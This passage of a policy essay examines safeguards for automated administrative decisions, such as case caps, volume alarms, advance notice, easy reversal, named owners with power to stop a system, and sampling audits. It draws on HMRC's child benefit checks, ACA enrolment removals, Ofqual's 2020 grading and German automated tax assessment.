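A limit on the number of cases reduces the harm from errors even if nobody knows which decisions are wrong. HMRC restarted its child benefit checks with a cap of 50 new cases a week, which would cover about 650 families in three months. At the first rollout's rate of wrongful suspensions, HMRC would have stopped payments to fewer than 400 eligible families instead of 14,156. It raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April 2026.

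An organisation can also set an alarm for sudden changes. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, according to Naito. An alarm set at twice the normal volume would have gone off.

Caps and alarms do little about an error that continues at a steady rate. A total can also stay stable while the cases behind it change, as HMRC found when its data began to cover five years instead of one. Limits also delay legitimate work. In 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists share papers, limited each person to two submissions a month, which restricts a productive researcher as much as someone posting machine-written papers.

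### Notice, reversal and similar cases

If an agency sends notice before a decision takes effect, as HMRC now does, the person affected can point out a mistake while it is still harmless. Notice works best for errors that the recipient can recognise and disprove, such as a wrong address or a job they never had. It is little use against errors in the recipient's favour, and it fails if the letter doesn't reach them.

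It can even make matters worse if the agency treats silence as proof. In September 2026 the Trump administration announced that it had removed 760,000 people from Affordable Care Act health plans because of fraud and improper enrolment. *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans* (Appleby, 2026) reports that the government had since reinstated a small number who should have kept their cover. Some policy experts suspected that it had removed others because they hadn't opened a letter or answered a call. The administration has given few details, so it isn't clear how much of the process was automated. People removed by mistake may not find out until they try to use their insurance. The government was examining another 419,000 sign-ups, and asked insurers to report by mid-to-late November how many of those people hadn't responded.

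Easy reversal limits the damage from errors that get past the other checks. HMRC told the National Audit Office that by mid-November 2025 it had automatically restored payments to about 40% of the eligible claimants. It couldn't say how long restoring a payment took on average, which matters to families waiting for the money. Reversal also doesn't undo harm that has already happened, such as a missed rent payment or a fraud record that an employer has seen.

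Once somebody confirms an error, the agency should search automatically for other cases with the same cause. HMRC did this when it ran the payroll check on people whose payments it had already stopped, which cleared thousands of families whether or not they had complained. This search is easiest when the system uses a fixed rule. With a language model, the agency can re-examine cases with the same type of document or the same model version, but it will probably need to sample them as well.

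### Somebody who can stop the system

None of these checks helps much unless somebody can act on the results. In the child benefit scheme, a cross-government board approved the sharing of travel data, but its remit didn't include how HMRC ran the enquiries, and HMRC had no duty to tell the board about dropping the payroll check. Inside HMRC, no single senior official was responsible for the scheme.

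A group of experts is a weak check if it has no power over how an algorithm is used. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group couldn't change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

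Naming an owner with the power to stop a system can shorten the time between discovering an error and shutting the system down, though it doesn't help find the error. At Knight Capital, that delay cost about $10 million a minute. The owner may hesitate if a shutdown would ruin their own results. HMRC mostly measured how much fraud and error the scheme prevented, and had little data on what claimants went through. An owner who saw only those measures would have had a reason to keep the scheme running.

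### The checks can go unread too

One objection to all these checks is that people can ignore their outputs as easily as the originals. Knight's staff received 97 emails about the fault before the market opened. GAO's tests with invented applicants gave much the same result in 2014–2016 and about a decade later, and the agency that runs the marketplace hadn't updated its fraud risk assessment since 2018.

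A check should come with a required response and a deadline. Suppose a benefit agency considers a 1% error rate among its suspensions tolerable. Every week an auditor reads a random sample of 100. If four or more are wrong, the system stops issuing new suspensions at noon on Friday unless the named owner has signed a written reason for continuing.

This rule would cause about one false alarm a year if the true error rate stayed at 1%. If the rate rose to 10%, the first week's sample would trigger the rule 99% of the time. A rise to 3% would take about three weeks to trigger it on average. These figures assume that the auditor notices every error. The suspensions should also stop if the auditor doesn't file a result. A missed audit would then interrupt the agency's savings, which managers are likely to notice, instead of letting the errors continue.

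The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gives states key dates for completing their samples of payments and denials, which makes it likely that somebody reads the sampled cases. But in sample after sample, at least 9% of denials have been improper, so completing the samples on time evidently hasn't been enough to fix the problem.

### When it is defensible to leave outputs unread

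An organisation can reasonably leave outputs unread if it has measured how often they are wrong, the harm from an error is small or easy to reverse, people can appeal, and somebody responsible learns of errors quickly. It has to measure the error rate for adverse decisions separately, for the reasons above.

A formal right of appeal isn't necessarily one that people can use. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that when insurers rejected patients' first appeals, patients took only 4% of those cases to an outside reviewer. The rest may have accepted the decision, or they may have been too ill or too tired to continue. A sampling audit can help distinguish these explanations. The U.S. Department of Labor's investigators record whether each person in the denial sample appealed, so a state can work out how many of the people wrongly denied had appealed.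 If hardly any had, the appeal process isn't protecting the people who need it.

A spam filter passes fairly easily, provided that it moves messages to a folder and doesn't delete them. Most mistakes do little harm, and the user can undo them with a click. Those clicks also give the provider a partial measure of the filter's errors. The weak point is that mistakes can go unnoticed, because people don't search for messages they aren't expecting. A job offer could sit in the folder until the deadline has passed. Anyone who runs an address for urgent or important messages, such as a police tip line, should have a person check the folder every day.

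Germany has allowed fully automated tax assessment since 2017. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* explains that officials must check the cases that a risk management system flags. German law also requires them to review enough randomly chosen cases, which can reveal errors that the risk system doesn't look for. If the computer accepts the taxpayer's figures and pays the refund, a mistake mostly costs the state money. The office can also issue an assessment that stays open for later review, and then correct it. These are good reasons to leave the output unread, although a taxpayer who has spent the money may struggle to repay it.

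The case is weaker if the computer reduces the refund. Deutscher Bundestag's *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026) explains that officials should normally let taxpayers comment before departing from their return to their disadvantage. But the office should skip this step when it relies on data that an employer or another body had to send electronically. So if a payroll error reduces the refund, the taxpayer gets no advance warning. An automated reduction could still be acceptable if the amount is small, the notice shows which figure the computer replaced, and the office corrects mistakes quickly.

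Canceling someone's benefits without a person reading the decision is usually unjustified. The woman in the invented case could lose her home before anyone corrected the record, and the agency had neither measured its errors nor given her a chance to respond. Notifying her, searching for duplicate payroll entries and reinstating her benefits quickly would all have helped, but someone would still have to show that these safeguards worked for people who don't answer letters. Until then, the agency could have a person with the payroll records read every decision to stop payments, and check only a sample of the decisions to continue them.

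HMRC moved in that direction after the restart, when it had a separate team check every case. It plans to increase the number of cases, and will then have to decide how many of them people can stop reading. It should base that decision on the results of the checks so far rather than on how many staff are available.
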